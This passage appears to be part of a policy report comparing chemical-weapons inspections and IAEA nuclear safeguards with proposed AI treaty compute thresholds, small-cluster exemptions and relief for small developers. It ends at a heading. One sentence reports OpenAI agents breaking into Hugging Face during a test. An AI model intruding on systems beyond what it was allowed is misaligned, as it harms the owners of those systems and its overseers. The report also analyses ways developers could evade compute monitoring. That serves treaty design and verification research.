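If the ink plant sets aside even 500 grams of thiodiglycol to make mustard gas for an attack, those 500 grams are a chemical weapon. That is far too little to trigger a declaration, so routine inspectors would not find it. Any state party can request a challenge inspection of another's site, declared or not, but none did in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The ban covers such small amounts but inspections mostly don't, so police or intelligence services have to find them.

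### Where the inspectors go

OPCW inspectors made 200 visits to industrial sites and laboratories in 2024. The last column below shows how long they would take to visit every site once at that rate.

| Group | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share visited | Time to visit all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years |
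| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years |

Inspections totalled 241 in each year from 2015 to 2019, fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led to recommendations for fuller declarations. Inspectors also found that another three plants should not have been on the inspection list. Only six of the 200 inspections involved sampling and analysis, so inspectors relied mostly on records and on what they could see.

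Critics have long argued that the other chemical plants get too few inspections. Some of these plants make many products in small batches and could switch to a weapons agent faster than a large phosgene works built for one product. The other chemical plants already receive more than two-thirds of all inspections, but there are so many that a typical plant can expect one visit in a generation. Many pose little danger, so targeting inspections more carefully at the flexible plants might help more than adding inspections.

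The treaty caps the number of inspections the OPCW can make each year at a country's Schedule 3 and other chemical plants combined. The cap is 3 plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 sites can receive 8 inspections a year, enough to cover 8 percent of them, while a country with 1,000 can receive 20, enough for 2 percent. The cap is therefore most restrictive, relative to the number of sites, in countries with the largest industries. A similar cap in an AI treaty would mainly limit inspections in the United States and China.

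These plants receive fewer and less thorough inspections than Schedule 2 plants. Inspectors must give five days' notice, may stay only 24 hours unless the visit is extended, and can see records only if the host state agrees that this would help.

More member states report activities than host inspections, but those that report are still only about half the total. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that reported activities for 2024, 21 of them late, and another 11 that filed to say they had none. When a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical crosses a border, both states are meant to report it, but 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold in 2023 had discrepancies.

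### What an AI treaty could copy

Setting the declaration threshold below the inspection threshold would work well for AI. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration thresholds are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds (UK government, 2025), so the OPCW learns about a site well before it becomes subject to inspection. An AI treaty could require notice of training runs above 10^24 FLOP and tests above 10^25. A developer that reported a run of 1.1 × 10^25 as 9 × 10^24 would avoid the tests, but the authority would still know about the run and could ask for the records. With a single threshold at 10^25, the authority might never learn of the run.

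Declaring plans before the year begins and results after it ends would also suit training runs. The five-day rule would suit them too, since developers sometimes extend a run that is going well. Two-sided reporting could work between a cloud company and the developer that rents its chips. The mismatches in chemical trade suggest that the treaty should first give both the same counting rules, or honest reports will produce hundreds of false alarms.

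The number of sites is less of a problem for AI. So few companies produce frontier models that an AI agency could visit every developer in the top tier each year. Inspecting the lower tiers would be much harder if they contained thousands of small developers.

The low-concentration rule treats a mixture as risky if someone can easily recover the dangerous chemical from it. An AI treaty should likewise assess a model by the capabilities a competent user can recover from it, especially if its weights are public, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

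An AI treaty could copy only part of the ban by purpose. It could prohibit anyone from building or using any model, however small, for a mass-casualty attack. This would make the ten-person company's distilled model illegal if the company meant it for such an attack. But many of the risks that worry governments can arise without a bad purpose. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and a ban on harmful purposes would not obviously have covered the company that ran the test. The type and amount of computing are also weak evidence of intention, because a run of 10^25 FLOP can produce a model that tutors students, hacks computers or does both.

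Miotti's draft treaty borrows some principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Besides limiting compute, it bans human-level AI and other "highly dangerous" systems, whatever their purpose and however little compute they took. The ban would cover an efficient small model, but the parties would need a test for human-level ability, which the draft does not supply. The chemical ban is easier to apply because a laboratory can identify sarin from a sample.

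### Where models differ from chemicals

The schedules work partly because the worst chemicals have little peaceful use. Governments can confine sarin to one small facility without harming an industry. The most dangerous general-purpose AI models are usually also the most valuable, so a top tier as strict as Schedule 1 would cost developers and their customers a great deal. A top tier based on a list of narrow abilities would be more realistic. Hardly anyone needs a model that can plan the production of a nerve agent, and a treaty could require developers to keep that ability out of released models. Hacking is harder to treat this way because defenders use the same skills to find and repair flaws.

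Thresholds by mass also make sense only if harm grows with the amount. Two tonnes of a precursor can make about twice as much mustard gas as one. But a model's weights can be copied almost for free, and a thief needs only one copy. The 100-gram exemption and the one-tonne ceiling therefore have no sensible equivalent for finished models. A FLOP count can measure the computation that went into a model, but not how many copies exist or who has them.

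Checking for theft also works differently for models than for chemicals. If a tonne of thiodiglycol disappears from a plant, the records of production, sales and stock should no longer add up. Someone who steals a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts copies on the developer's machines may find nothing missing. Inspectors would need logs of who had access to the weights and how much data left the site. They can still count chips and chip-hours, much as they count tonnes of a chemical, but that only helps them check how developers train models.

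The limit on reaction vessels restricts how fast a facility could make a large stock of nerve agent if a government decided to break the treaty. The cap on cluster speed in *A Narrow Path* would similarly restrict how fast anyone could train a banned model, giving other states time to respond.

Finally, unlike a chemical, a model can improve after release. If later improvements are worth a fivefold increase in training compute, the low end of the range Heim and Koessler cite, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could come to perform like one trained with 10^25 without crossing the threshold for the higher tier. An AI treaty would therefore have to require that models be retested and moved between tiers. It would also need a different rule for ending duties. Three years after an ink plant stops making thiodiglycol, there may be little left to inspect, but a developer can keep a dangerous model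 indefinitely. The duty to secure the weights should last as long as the developer holds them.

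## Small amounts in nuclear safeguards: exemptions and significant quantities

A research laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year is automatically exempt from declarations and inspections. Nuclear agreements also allow for small amounts, but with more conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, exempts small holdings only at a government's request.

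The IAEA also plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This figure has no effect on a state's duties, so a state that diverts a tenth of a significant quantity to a weapon has still broken its agreement.

### Exemptions at a state's request

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of records, reports and inspections. The model text for their agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, but not mining or ore processing. The full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Enrichment raises the share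 of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

Paragraph 36 of the model safeguards agreement lets a state request exemptions for low-risk materials and uses: gram quantities of nuclear material in instrument sensors, recoverable nuclear material in non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics, and plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, an isotope used mainly as a heat source.

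Paragraph 37 exempts material by amount, whatever its use. At any one time, the exempted material in a state may not exceed:

- one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium weighted as explained below
- ten tonnes of natural uranium and of depleted uranium (what is left after enrichment) that is more than 0.5 percent uranium-235
- twenty tonnes of depleted uranium at or below 0.5 percent
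- twenty tonnes of thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into a usable fuel.

Plutonium counts towards the one-kilogram limit at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts at its weight times its enrichment, so 5 kilograms at 20 percent count as 1 kilogram. Below 20 percent, the formula is:

counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment²

Each kilogram of fuel enriched to 5 percent counts as 5 × 0.05², or 0.0125 kilograms. A state could therefore exempt 80 kilograms of this fuel if it exempted no plutonium or other enriched uranium. If it also exempted 500 grams of plutonium, it could exempt only 40 kilograms of the fuel. The formula applies one limit to different materials, much as an AI treaty might count different chip models in units of one standard chip.

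Because the limits apply to the whole country, a government cannot exempt more material by dividing it among ten laboratories. A company can't claim the exemption directly. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*, the US government may request the exemption, and the Commission tells the licence holder if the IAEA grants it. The model agreement provides for safeguards to resume if someone processes or stores exempted material together with safeguarded material.

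### The small quantities protocol

Many countries have no nuclear facilities and almost no nuclear material. Since the 1970s, the IAEA has offered them a small quantities protocol, which is added to a state's safeguards agreement and suspends most of the agreement's detailed provisions. To qualify, a state must keep its total holdings within the limits of paragraph 37, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024). It must also have no nuclear material in a facility, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains.

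The original 1974 text made these conditions impossible to check. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) points out that the text suspended all inspections and the initial report, in which a state lists its nuclear material. The IAEA granted the protocol if it had no information suggesting that the state was ineligible, and in doing so gave up most of its means of obtaining such information.

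In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees safeguards, found that the original protocol was a weakness in the system, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The Board approved a revised text that restores the requirement for an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect. A state must also tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and a state that already has or plans one no longer qualifies for the protocol. Routine inspections and most of the regular accounting reports remain suspended, so the protocol still saves a small country most of the work.

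The Board could change the standard text, but each state with a protocol already in force had to agree to the new version in an exchange of letters. By 30 June 2025, 86 states had a protocol based on the revised text and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). After changes by Grenada and Kyrgyzstan, the number on the original text fell to 11 by the end of the year, the Egyptian news site El Balad reports, citing the IAEA's annual statement.

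The IAEA has responded by refusing to vouch for these states. For 2024, it reached conclusions about the peaceful use of nuclear material in 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The IAEA said the other 15 all had the original protocol. The EU (2026) urged the remaining countries to update their protocols or give them up at the Board's meeting in June 2026. The lack of a conclusion may embarrass a government, but it doesn't oblige it to let inspectors in.

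Saudi Arabia shows why a state's eligibility needs regular checking. It kept the original protocol while it built a small research reactor in Riyadh and planned nuclear power stations. It remained eligible as long as it held little nuclear material and had not put any into the reactor. The original protocol required information about a new facility only about six months before nuclear material arrived. The revised protocol excludes states that have or plan a facility, so switching to it would not have been enough. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol in 2024, which brought the whole safeguards agreement into operation.

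An AI treaty could likewise exempt a country with no large computing clusters from most reporting. It should still require an initial declaration of the country's chips, notice of any plan to build a large data centre, and access for inspectors who doubt the declaration. If notice is due only when training begins, other governments may learn of a new AI programme after the chips are in place.

### How significant quantities guide inspections

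Under paragraph 28 of the model agreement, safeguards aim at the "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes. The paragraph doesn't specify these quantities by weight. The IAEA sets them separately, at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched below that level.

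The IAEA decides what counts as timely detection by estimating a material's conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a weapon. It bases its inspection goal on both the significant quantity and the conversion time.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
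| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For a store of 30 kilograms of separated plutonium, inspectors would therefore try to check often and accurately enough to notice within a month if 8 kilograms disappeared. But converting plutonium metal into weapon parts takes less than half a month, so a state that removed the metal just after an inspection could finish the parts before the next one.

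The limit on exemptions is much stricter for the most dangerous materials. A state can exempt at most an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium, but a whole significant quantity of natural uranium. This makes sense because natural uranium cannot fuel a bomb until someone enriches it or uses it to make plutonium in a reactor. Both processes require large plants that inspectors have other ways of finding.

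The IAEA now also uses significant quantities to plan inspections for a whole country. Its 2025 report describes an analysis of every route a state could take to acquire weapons material, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant. Experts from the member states helped define a model secret plant and standard times for processing one significant quantity in it. Routes that would take two years or less are "near term", and those of five years or more are "long term". The IAEA checks short routes and those involving more sensitive material more often and more intensively. By mid-2025, it had applied the refined method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

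### Ten significant quantities in doubt

The IAEA can miss its goal even when inspectors have full access to a plant. Paragraph 30 of the model agreement tells the IAEA to state how much material is unaccounted for at each site over a given period, and how accurate that figure is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the plutonium accounts almost never balance exactly. Some of the plutonium is in solution or stuck to pipes, and every measurement has an error. If the plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the overall measurement uncertainty is 1 percent, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, are in doubt. The accounts could be 80 kilograms short without any theft, and a theft of 8 kilograms would be well within the error.

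If the 1 percent is a standard deviation, the usual measure of random error, even larger losses could go unnoticed. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss while accepting a false alarm in 5 percent of years, the missing amount would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or roughly 260 kilograms (33 significant quantities).

Balancing the accounts every month reduces the uncertainty to 6.7 kilograms, just below one significant quantity, because the plant handles only about 667 kilograms a month. But someone who took 2 kilograms each month would stay well within the monthly error and have three significant quantities by the end of the year. Adding up the monthly results would reveal this pattern only if the errors were mostly random. If one instrument always read 1 percent too high, the error would again accumulate to 80 kilograms by the end of the year.

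For this reason, the model agreement treats accounting as the main safeguard but adds containment and surveillance devices, such as seals and cameras. A camera on the only exit from a plutonium store can show that nobody removed anything, even when weighing the plutonium cannot.

### Whether the values are too high

In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argue that the IAEA's significant quantities are far too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and later designs could work with much less. They wanted the IAEA to cut its values about eightfold, which would lower the plutonium value to 1 kilogram.

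The IAEA has kept its significant quantity for plutonium at 8 kilograms. It says this is larger than the smallest amount that could explode because it allows for material lost during conversion and manufacture. The figure also reflects expert advice that a country making its first weapon would probably choose a simple design and waste some material. On these assumptions, 8 kilograms is plausible, since it is about a third more than the amount in the Nagasaki bomb.

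Cochran and Paine have the better case when a country has skilled designers or has obtained a tested design. Their figure would also undermine the exemption in paragraph 37, because if 1 kilogram is enough for a weapon, a state can already exempt a full significant quantity of plutonium from safeguards.

Inspectors would find it hard to apply a lower value at the largest plants. With a significant quantity of 1 kilogram, the plant in the example would have 80 significant quantities in doubt each year, and almost seven in each monthly account. The IAEA would have to rely even more on cameras and seals there, and visit many small stores more often. These difficulties are a reason to keep an inspection goal that inspectors can meet, but they do not make 8 kilograms a better estimate of the amount needed for a weapon.

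### The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft AI treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, would similarly exempt clusters of up to 16 H100 chips from monitoring. MIRI's staff assess this limit by calculating how long an exempt cluster would need to carry out a banned training run, much as the IAEA uses conversion time.

In 730 days, 16 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed could perform:

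16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (730 × 86,400) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

At a more realistic 40 percent of that speed, the run would take about five years. By then the chips would be old, and a developer that waited for newer ones might finish sooner.

The reassuring five-year figure depends on the number format. H100s are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would cut the time at 40 percent of peak speed to two and a half years. At 50 percent, the run would again take 730 days. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent when they estimate what training runs cost, so two years may be close to what a competent developer could achieve.

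The limit also protects much less against breaches of the draft's lower thresholds, which are 10^22 FLOP for declaring a run and 10^23 FLOP for post-training. The following times assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of full speed.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
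| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

An exempt cluster could thus exceed the post-training limit in six months, and in less than three weeks it could complete a run that the developer should have declared. Memory would restrict which models it could train. Sixteen H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough for ordinary full training of a model with perhaps 80 billion parameters. Running a finished model takes far less memory, so the same cluster could run a stolen model with 400 billion parameters. The 16-chip limit therefore does little to prevent the use of dangerous models that already exist.

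MIRI's staff doubt that anyone could reliably monitor clusters this small. They add only that a 730-day run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected. Scher and colleagues list ways to find hidden chips, including sales records, power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Power use would hardly help here, because 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home electric car chargers. Sales records are more promising for new chips, but many existing chips have already changed hands.

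Unlike paragraph 37, a limit for each cluster does not restrict the national total. A country could have a thousand separate clusters of 16 chips, all exempt. If their owners linked them with fast enough connections, the 16,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days. MIRI's plan to track chip production would make this harder to hide. A treaty could also copy the nuclear rule and cap the number of unmonitored chips in each state, with the government responsible for allocating them.

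### Missing chip-hours at a large site

The plutonium example suggests that small clusters may not be the largest gap in such a treaty. A monitored site with 100,000 H100s, used mostly to answer customers' questions and running at 40 percent of full speed, would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If inspectors could account for this work to within 1 percent, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would remain in doubt. That is enough for 12 training runs at MIRI's limit, and an exempt cluster of 16 chips would need about 60 years to perform as much.

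Compute inspectors have some advantages over nuclear inspectors. They can count chips exactly, and software or hardware could keep a continuous record of what each chip does. But someone has to protect that record from tampering by the operator, much as the IAEA protects its seals and cameras. A margin of error that is acceptable for deciding whether one developer must file a notice would be far too large for detecting forbidden runs. The European Commission's 30 percent margin, applied to this site's annual compute, could hide more than 300 of them.

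### Why no agreed significant quantity of compute exists

The IAEA could base its figure of 8 kilograms on nuclear weapons that several countries had already built and tested, with an allowance for waste. Nobody has built the superintelligence that MIRI fears, so negotiators could not check MIRI's figure of 10^24 FLOP against a test result.

Governments would also have to agree on which outcome the quantity is meant to prevent. A significant quantity of plutonium is defined by one well-understood outcome, a nuclear explosion. With AI, one government may worry about models that help make biological weapons, another about automated hacking, and a third about losing control of AI. Each danger may require a different amount of compute, and a small model built for one task may need very little.

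The amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon changes slowly because it depends on physics and on design skills that few countries have. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about threefold each year, and says more recent data suggest a much faster decline. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell threefold each year, 8 kilograms would become less than 1 kilogram in two years.

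Compute also differs from plutonium in that nobody can stockpile it. A bomb uses up its plutonium, but a chip that has finished one training run can start another. Inspectors therefore learn little from counting chips unless they also know how long the chips have been running and what they were used for. The closest equivalent to a conversion time is the time a given cluster needs to reach the prohibited amount of compute.

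The range of proposals reflects these difficulties. The IAEA and its critics disagree by a factor of eight about how much plutonium is a significant quantity. Among the treaty drafts that would ban training above a stated amount of compute, the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

Negotiators could still adopt a provisional figure for planning inspections. Suppose they chose 10^24 FLOP and wanted inspectors to discover a forbidden run before it finished. At the speeds in the table, inspectors would have to check a site with 100 chips more than once every ten months and a site with 1,000 more than once a month. A site with 10,000 would need continuous monitoring. If the figure proved too high, the agency could inspect more often, and no one would have gained a right to train a dangerous model. The figure should stay out of the treaty's main text, as the kilogram values stay out of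 INFCIRC/153, so that the agency can lower it without asking every government to ratify the change.

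## Combining triggers and exempting small developers

Thresholds on compute, revenue and capability each misclassify some developers, so drafters often combine them. They can apply the full duties to developers that exceed both of two thresholds, or to those that exceed either one. They can also use one main threshold and add a capability test to catch dangerous models below it. This choice determines which small developers face the full duties, and therefore how much relief a treaty needs to offer them.

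### "And", "or" and backstop rules

Adding a condition with "and" can only shrink the group of developers that a rule covers, so the rule misses every dangerous developer that falls below either threshold. Using "or" instead can only enlarge the group, but the rule then covers every harmless developer that exceeds either threshold. Neither rule covers a developer below both thresholds.

The table applies four rules to five invented developers, with thresholds of 10^25 FLOP of compute and $500 million in revenue. It assumes that the treaty is meant to prevent catastrophes, that the small firm's distilled model is dangerously good at hacking, and that the bank's model is not.

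| Developer | Should the rule cover it? | Compute alone | Compute and revenue | Compute or revenue | Compute with capability backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $40 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, almost no sales | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| State laboratory: 10^26 FLOP, no revenue | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
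| Bank fine-tuning a bought model: 10^22 FLOP, $50 billion | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| Small firm distilling a near-frontier model: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $100 million | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | Yes, if someone tests the model |

A compute threshold alone misses only the distilled model. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover that model, but also every harmless model trained with that much compute. Raising it to the American figure would also miss the state laboratory's run, which used exactly 10^26 FLOP, because the American threshold covers only runs above that amount.

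The "and" rule has the same structure as the test the American state laws use for their heaviest duties, and it wrongly exempts three developers. The start-up's run was two-thirds the size of the large laboratory's and cost about $140 million at the chip price Heim and Koessler assume. Replacing the revenue test with a threshold of $100 million in compute spending would cover the start-up. It would still miss the small firm and the state laboratory, whose run cost about $70 million at the same chip price.

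The "or" rule covers the bank because of its size, although the bank has barely changed the model it bought. Airlines and supermarket chains that fine-tune a customer-service chatbot would have the same duties, and their reports could overwhelm a small agency. Despite this extra coverage, the rule misses the distilled model.

The bank's result also depends on how the law counts compute. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, explains that California adds up the compute from initial training and later fine-tuning. If the bank bought a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, its own fine-tuning would add only 0.005 percent to that total. But under a broad reading of the law, the bank would count as the developer of a model above the threshold, and its revenue would make it a large developer. The "and" rule would then misclassify every developer in the table except the large laboratory.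 The European Commission's one-third rule for modified models avoids this problem.

The backstop gives the right result for all five, but only if the authority finds the distilled model. If testers examine only models above the compute threshold, the combination works as an "and" rule and the small firm escapes the obligations. The authority therefore has to be able to test models below the threshold too. Requiring developers to report runs above 10^24 FLOP would alert it to this firm.

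A capability backstop is less predictable for small firms than a compute threshold, because a firm may not know how its model will perform. The full duties should therefore begin when the authority tells the firm the result. Before then, the firm should face penalties only for breaking the basic duties that apply to everyone or for hiding a capability it knew about.

### What the duties cost

Evidence on compliance costs is poor and mostly consists of forecasts. For simple reporting, the best-documented figure comes from a rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required quarterly reports from companies with models or computing clusters above certain technical thresholds. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At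 $100.61 an hour, the wage a California study used for lawyers, that is about $33,500 a year per company.

Industry groups told the department that its estimate was much too low. One executive put the annual cost at between $570,000 and $815,500, though her company handles cryptocurrency payments. Official estimates of paperwork are often too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by congressional auditors that found one estimate up to $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

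Estimates for broader duties differ even more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. It used a strict European Parliament draft rather than the final Act, and The Future Society was arguing for stronger rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models, and of up to 17 percent added to development costs. Both figures are upper limits, and neither is specific to frontier developers.

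A fixed cost matters far more to a small developer. €400,000 would add about 0.3 percent to the cost of the start-up's $140 million run but more than 11 percent to that of the small firm's $3.5 million run. The largest developers would hardly notice it, since *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But reporting is among the cheaper duties. Protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service requires permanent security staff, and that cost is not much lower for a small company.

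### The arguments over exemptions

Small developers argue that uniform duties would leave the largest companies in control of the industry. A company with twelve employees has to take an engineer away from the product to do compliance work, for which a company with thousands can hire a whole department. Appenzeller and Perault predict a more concentrated market with fewer choices for customers. They add that a small developer has to spend heavily just to compete, and estimate that as much as 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run.

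Thresholds can also come to cover small developers by accident. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for models above 1 billion parameters. Appenzeller and Perault point out that two years later most commercial models exceeded that figure. Market concentration could also harm safety. If only three companies could afford to comply, governments would depend on them for technical advice, and outside researchers would have fewer models to study. Many small developers' models are well behind the frontier, so testing them thoroughly would be expensive and prevent little harm.

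The safety case against exempting small developers is that a model that helps someone release a dangerous pathogen could harm just as many people whether its developer is small or large. Small developers may also be more prone to safety and security failures, because they may have nobody monitoring the network at night, no separate team to test the model, and investors who need a release before the money runs out.

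Thieves will target the developer with the weakest protection, and an exemption for small developers would help them find it. An exemption could also move risky work to small developers, because a large company could fund an independent one to do work that the large company would otherwise have to report. Arnold and Bernardo warn that an easily circumvented threshold may become useless once a few actors show how to get around it.

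The argument for safety is stronger when a model has a dangerous ability, but small developers have the better argument on paperwork and on models that are clearly behind the frontier. Security is the hardest duty to settle because it is expensive but essential. The start-up found $140 million for computing, so it can reasonably pay for security. The small firm may need public help, or may have to keep its weights with a host that can protect them, and it should not hold the model if neither is available.

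### Forms of relief

Full exemption is the simplest relief, but it gives the authority no information about the developer. It suits developers whose models are below the notice threshold and show no sign of a dangerous ability. For other small developers, a treaty can offer lighter duties, more time or help with costs.

California's law is a good example of how to give small developers a lighter duty. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess risks and report a serious danger. Only large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update whistleblowers every month, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Such a channel would provide little anonymity in a company of twelve people, so little is lost by waiving it.

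Extra time to comply helps a growing developer find an auditor or write a risk plan. It should not cover security, because someone could steal the model's weights on the first day. Help with costs leaves the duty intact, so it is the best relief for a small firm with a dangerous model. For example, a public institute could run the required tests for free, funded by fees from large developers.

Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exempting individual models, such as one that has fallen out of use or has not materially contributed to a given risk after months of deployment. The second reason is weak for rare catastrophes, since several months without an incident do not show that a model is harmless. An authority could still grant such exemptions if they were temporary and the developer supplied test results.

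Some duties should apply to every developer above the notice threshold or with a model that reaches a dangerous capability level, whatever its size:

- giving notice of the training run
- reporting serious incidents
- protecting the weights of a model at or above the warning level
- answering the authority truthfully and giving testers access
- obeying an order to pause training or withdraw a model.

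Incident reporting places little burden on a developer that has no incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Skadden notes that the reports are exempt from public records laws and that the state will publish only anonymised summaries, so a small firm can report a failure without exposing its trade secrets.

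Academic research needs little special treatment under a high compute threshold. If a university does train a frontier model, the treaty should exempt it from fees and annual audits but still require it to give notice, test the model and secure it. Otherwise a company could avoid those duties by paying a university to train a model and hand over the weights. The treaty should withdraw the exemption if a company funds most of the training run or receives the model.

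Arnold and Bernardo favour a general exemption for open-weight models, which regulators could narrow later. To narrow it, a regulator would have to show that open models materially increase a specific risk, that milder restrictions would not be enough, and that the new restriction is narrow. Arnold and Bernardo considered the open models of early 2025 clearly beneficial on balance, and this test protects such models well. But it works badly for a model that first shows a dangerous ability after release, when nobody can recall the copies. A treaty could waive much of the paperwork for open models, since outsiders can examine the weights, but still require capability tests before release.

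### What French companies do at 50 employees

An exemption with a sharp cutoff gives developers a reason to stay just below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a steep drop in their number at 50.

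They used the distorted pattern to estimate the cost of the laws. In their model, some productive companies stop at 49 employees to avoid the duties, while companies above the threshold hire fewer people because each worker costs more. The estimated burden equals a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The estimated loss is 3.4 percent of GDP if wages adjust only partly, as they do in France, and 1.3 percent if wages can fall freely. Workers lose most, and small companies gain because they pay lower wages without having to meet the duties.

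With flexible wages, almost all of the 1.3 percent is the cost of complying, and only 0.02 percent of GDP is output lost because companies are the wrong size. With less flexible wages, most of the loss comes from unemployment. Smoothing the threshold would therefore recover only part of the cost, and reducing the cost of complying might help more.

A later paper, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), challenges the bulge by comparing the size that companies declare on their tax returns with payroll records. The bulge at 49 disappears in the payroll data. The share of companies that under-report their size rises from about 50 to 70 percent around the threshold, which suggests that many hire a fiftieth worker without declaring it. Companies are also more likely to have a works council when their declared size is above the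 threshold, at about 60 percent compared with 25 percent below it.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much, because France had 2,190 inspectors and threatened heavy fines. They also found that annual working hours rose by about 3.6 percent just below 50 employees, which is hard to explain by false headcounts. But a wrong headcount on the tax form carries no tax penalty, as Askenazy and colleagues explain, so inspectors had little reason to check it. Askenazy and colleagues' evidence casts doubt on the 3.4 percent estimate, because the estimate assumes that companies above the threshold obey the law.

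A more recent study, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), finds a small real effect. It confirms that reliable payroll data show no spike at 49 employees, but it finds about 4,400 more companies with 30 to 49 employees than a smooth distribution would predict, and those companies grow slightly more slowly. The threshold may discourage growth well before a company reaches it, although other causes are possible.

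AI developers are too few and too different for these percentages to apply to them. A French company that stays below the threshold gives up workers, while a developer that stops a run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP uses only 1 percent less compute than it would at 10^25 and loses hardly any capability. Staying below a compute threshold would therefore do little economic harm, but could leave several nearly identical models outside the treaty. The misreporting is a more useful warning, so the authority should check each developer's declared compute against cloud bills or chip records and use the same figure for every duty.

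### Softening a sharp threshold

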